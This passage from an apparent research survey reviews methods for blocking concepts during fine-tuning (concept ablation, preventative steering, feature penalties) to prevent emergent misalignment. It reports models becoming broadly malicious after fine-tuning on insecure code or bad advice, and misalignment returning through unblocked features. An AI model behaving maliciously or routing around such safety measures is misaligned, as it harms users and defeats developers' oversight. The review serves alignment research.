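| Shuffled top modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Without any removal, accuracy was 95.7% at step 7,000 and 99.4% at step 10,000. Each sequence contains three tokens besides the repeated one, so guessing among them would score 33%. At step 7,000, removing a single top mode reduced accuracy to about that level. In every seed, removing the top modes did more damage than either control.

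The shuffled control is weaker than it looks, because removing five random directions out of 13,472 removes, on average, only about 0.04% of a gradient's squared length, which hardly restricts learning. A good control has to remove about as much as the intervention does, as Şahin and colleagues did when they ignored as many random tokens as HAPAX ignored. The similar-movement control is better, but it uses the closest match available, which may not be close for a mode with unusually large movement. It also matches how far the original run moved, not how much gradient the projection removes in the new run.

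Even an exact match in size would leave room for doubt, because a large part of the gradient can contribute little to learning. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) split each update into the part along the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where most of the gradient usually points, and the remainder. Training on the first part alone stalled or diverged, while training on the remainder worked about as well as normal. Similarly, the slope in a steep-sided valley points mostly across the valley, but the way down runs along the floor.

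A control can also show that an intervention is too severe to be informative. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports an experiment that confined networks' gradients to 16 directions out of about 290,000. None of the 12 runs generalised. Confining the gradients to a different set of 16 directions had the same result, so the failure does not show that any particular directions matter.

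Honarvar's experiment shows that some directions matter much more than others for learning this task within 10,000 steps. It doesn't identify a mechanism, since each mode spreads across the whole network. Honarvar also took the modes from a completed run with the same seed, so the projection blocked the way this particular network would have learned the task. There may be another way that takes longer to learn.

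None of the runs without their top modes had reached 90% accuracy when training stopped at step 10,000, but their average scores were still rising, by 5 to 14 points over the last 3,000 steps. Honarvar notes that the runs might eventually have recovered. Truong and colleagues' clamped networks had looked just as stuck at step 20,000, so it would be worth continuing Honarvar's runs for several times as long.

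## Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a finished language model to a new purpose by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples. They can update all the weights or use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

A model can learn more from fine-tuning than its developers intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Several groups have tried to prevent this by blocking the unwanted concept inside the network during fine-tuning, then lifting the block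 and testing the model.

To block a concept, an experimenter first has to find it in the network's activations. At each layer and position, these are a list of several thousand numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. The simplest way to find the direction is to average the activations over answers that show a trait, such as malice, and subtract the average over answers that do not. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has a direction, and people can often tell what it stands for from the texts that activate it.

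### Removing a direction while the model learns

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Find candidate directions, either with a sparse autoencoder or by looking for the directions along which the activations vary most. Pick out the ones that stand for the unwanted concept.
2. Fine-tune the model, removing those directions from its activations in every forward pass.
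3. Stop removing them, and test the model.

For a single direction v of length 1, the second step replaces the activations h with

h − (h·v)v

Honarvar applied the same projection to gradients. Here it acts on the activations, which also blocks the gradient along v at that point. Later layers never receive the part of h along v, so changing that part cannot reduce the loss.

The estimand is the lasting effect of a schedule after the intervention ends:

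E[Y(direction removed during fine-tuning, restored for the test)] − E[Y(ordinary fine-tuning)]

Both groups need the same data and the same number of steps, or the difference will include the effect of the extra training.

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that only these two models were tested and that someone must interpret the features again for each new model.

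Drake and Eberstadt tried the method on a third model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the results with those from removing a random direction. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and took the method's direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. The table shows the share of 800 answers to unrelated questions that were both coherent and misaligned.

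| Direction removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.75% |
| Random | 4.4% |
| Misalignment | 1.6% |

The gap between the last two rows is too large to be explained by the sampling of answers, but each row is a single run, so the seed could explain it. When they repeated ordinary fine-tuning with four seeds, one model gave too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. The random control may also be weak. They matched the two directions in length, but projecting out a random direction usually removes very little, whatever its length, as with Honarvar's shuffled modes.

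The model still learned to write insecure code, though perhaps less well. It did so 8.0% of the time with the misalignment direction removed and 10.4% of the time with the random direction removed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was 27.8% on what appears to be the same measure.

### Supplying the direction instead

*Preventative steering* instead adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops afterwards. The idea is that the model doesn't need to learn what the experimenter already supplies. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in their 2025 paper on *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits.

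Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how this works in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on data full of malicious advice. They calculated the vector v for "evil" from the model's answers under prompts that asked for evil and for its opposite. During fine-tuning they replaced h with h + εv at one layer, where ε sets the strength. They then stopped adding the vector and had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

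| Strength ε during fine-tuning | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

At ε = 2, a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. Matching the length is a valid control because the experimenter adds the whole vector regardless of the activations.

The vector also interfered with harmless learning. When every training answer was in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, while fine-tuning with the vector at ε = 2 produced 50.8%.

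*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) tested whether a model could learn 1,000 recent facts without hallucinating more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also increased hallucination. When the hallucination vector was added during training, hallucination stayed at its original level and accuracy reached 79%. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning instead, strongly enough to bring hallucination down to the same level, cut accuracy to 37%.

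Other results for hallucination are much worse. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination, and all three still scored at least 70% for the trait at the highest steering strength. Grant and colleagues lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Both teams added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer and used data that encouraged hallucination only indirectly. Either difference could explain Chen and Arditi's better result.

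Tang and colleagues also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Adding the hallucination vector during training cut compliance on one test from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most of the drop came at strengths that barely reduced hallucination. The vector therefore affected refusal more than hallucination, which badly violates the exclusion condition, even though the side effect is beneficial. The comparison with unsteered fine-tuning on the same data shows that the vector, not the extra training, caused the drop, although each condition had only one run.

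### Why opposite interventions can have similar results

Suppose that an activation's component along v starts at 1, and that the fine-tuning data would fit best if it were 5. Training adjusts the network until the total, including anything the experimenter adds or subtracts, is 5. This gives different values once the experimenter stops:

| During fine-tuning | Component along v afterwards |
|---|---|
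| No intervention | 5 |
| Add 4 | 1 |
| Add 6 | −1 |
| Remove the whole component | About 1 |
| Subtract 4 | 9 |

Adding 4 and removing the component both remove the training pressure to move the network along v. With 4 added, the network needs no further change to fit the data, whereas with the component removed, no change to it can affect the loss.

Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this picture. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's own activations had moved 5.7 units towards evil. After fine-tuning with the vector at ε = 2, they had moved 7.0 units away from it, as in the third row. The effect of ε on the loss shows why:

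dL/dε = Σ ∇L·v

The sum runs over all the positions where the experimenter adds the vector. While this quantity is negative, adding more of v would lower the loss, so training pushes the network towards v. The loss is lowest where the quantity reaches zero, and beyond that point training pushes the network away from v. In the untrained model, the loss was lowest at about ε = 0.75, well below the strength used in the experiment.

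Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can lower the trait even when the training data do not encourage it. Chen and Arditi fine-tuned a model on ordinary medical answers while adding the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, and both traits fell from their original levels to nearly zero.

Adding v during training and removing it can both block the behaviour, so more of v during training does not simply lead to more of the behaviour afterwards. Both interventions change how much moving the network along v reduces the training loss. Their success suggests that this movement is part of how the model normally acquires the behaviour, but it does not show whether v produces the behaviour in the finished model. Showing that requires an intervention at test time.

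Even the claim about acquisition needs care. Grant and colleagues also left the activations alone and changed only the gradient along v, at every layer. Forcing it to point away from evil cut the score from 90.0 to 0.5, and forcing it towards evil on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. But when they set the gradient along v to zero, the score was still 89.6. The model therefore learned the trait without any direct push along v, so removing that push cannot be the whole explanation for why blocking works. (Forcing the gradient towards evil also made many answers incoherent, so that part of the result is harder to interpret.)

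The model might also treat the added vector as a cue, learning to be evil only when the vector is present. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) raises this possibility for a related method, which includes a request for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and omits the request at test time. Random vectors failed, which counts against the idea that any cue would work, but an evil vector might be an especially effective cue. Adding the vector back after training would help test this. If the model had learned to be evil on cue, the vector should make it much more evil than it makes the original model.

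### When subtraction backfires

In the last row of the invented example, subtracting v during training makes the behaviour worse afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt found the same effect when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they subtracted the misalignment direction during training, the figure rose to 49.7%. The increase was at least 23 points with each of three seeds, while subtracting a random direction left misalignment at or below its usual level.

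They conclude that removing the direction helps when the training data are covertly harmful, like insecure code, but can backfire when the data are openly harmful, like bad medical advice. The two experiments also differ in other ways. With insecure code they projected the direction out, whereas with medical advice they subtracted a fixed amount, which the model could offset by producing more of the direction. The medical advice experiment also used a smaller model and updated all its weights instead of using LoRA. Projecting the direction out during training on medical advice would show whether the data or the kind of intervention made the difference.

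The same arithmetic applies to another of their results, that adding the misalignment direction while training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment. They infer that pushing a model along the direction is not enough to teach it the behaviour, but we would expect the same result even if it were, because preventative steering stops a model from learning a trait by adding a direction during training.

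### Learning a behaviour and expressing it

A direction carries the *expression* of a behaviour if the finished model uses that direction to produce the behaviour, and it carries the *learning* of a behaviour if the model relies on that direction during training to acquire it.

Drake and Eberstadt have good evidence that a fine-tuned model's misalignment direction contributes to the expression of misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, then removed this direction at test time. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. About half the misaligned behaviour remained, so the direction accounts for only part of its expression.

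The evidence suggests that moving along the direction helps the model learn to write insecure code but isn't necessary. Adding the direction to the model before fine-tuning made insecure code easier to predict, so moving along it is one way to reduce the loss. It also made secure code easier to predict, by about 70% as much, so most of this benefit is not specific to insecure code. With full fine-tuning (updating all the weights) instead of LoRA, the model learned to write insecure code while moving slightly away from the direction, and only 0.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

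If ablating a concept's direction at test time doesn't change the finished model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ablated the direction a probe had found and then trained a new probe on the ablated activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case, so other directions still carried the information. Blocking a direction during training can also leave the concept recoverable. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that when image classifiers were trained with a concept projected out, a more flexible probe could still recover the concept from how the activations varied together.

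### The study of warnings

The sharpest reported contrast between the two kinds of intervention is in *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which studies training data that includes vulnerable code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Before fine-tuning, a small language model wrote vulnerable code in 16.7% of its answers. After training on code with warnings, it did so in 76.7%, not much lower than the 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without them. The model trained with warnings also reproduced them every time.

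Enkhbayar then chose four sparse-autoencoder features that were active when a model wrote vulnerable code. Setting these features to zero at test time left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%. Fine-tuning with them set to zero reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar concludes that the association lies deep in the weights and that only training can remove it.

If the features caused the difference, they would contribute to learning the behavior without clearly contributing to its expression. But Enkhbayar reports no control that had the same additional fine-tuning without the ablation, so the extra training alone could explain the fall. Enkhbayar also doesn't say what data this fine-tuning used or how long it lasted. If the data were secure code, ordinary fine-tuning might have lowered the rate just as much. Earlier in the study, training on secure examples lowered the original model's rate from 16.7%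 to 10.0%.

A proper test would need a second control, with random features set to zero, to show that these four in particular mattered. Anyone running it would also need to specify the model, because the features come from an autoencoder made for Gemma-2-2B, while the figures for warnings come from Llama-3.2-3B, and the features of one model do not carry over to the other.

The failure at test time is also hard to interpret. Enkhbayar suggests that redundant circuits compensated for the missing features, which would be a form of self-repair, but the features may have been the wrong ones. Telling the model that its training might be compromised also reduced vulnerable code to 0%, so training was not the only way to change the behaviour.

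### Learning a way round the block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised features instead of removing them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which normally made 40% of its answers on a general test misaligned. From a sparse autoencoder they chose 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, training minimised

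L + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty was reversed for features whose activations fall with misalignment. In both cases, the penalty is zero unless the activation moves in the harmful direction.

With a strong penalty, misalignment fell to 2.8%, averaged over three seeds, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. However, 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one prevented most of this incoherence and still reduced misalignment to about 3%. Penalising random features reduced misalignment much less or not at all.

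These results come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so its return did not depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment. A new search of that layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The misalignment had apparently returned through features that the first penalty did not cover.

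How readily a model finds another route probably depends on what the training data reward. A model can fit examples of bad financial advice without general malice, at least for a while, because such advice does not require it. When the data reward the blocked behaviour itself, researchers may even want the model to find another route. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the directions that a model used to refuse harmful requests and trained it to refuse without them. The model learned to refuse along new directions, and repeating the process made it harder to trick.

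A good result immediately after fine-tuning may not last through further training. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that an unwanted capability does not return, and the amount of ordinary training after the block may matter, as it did for BERT after its penalty was removed. Measuring the network's weights cannot replace this check. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments that wrote a steering effect permanently into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. The edit survived, but in some runs the model returned to its old behaviour.
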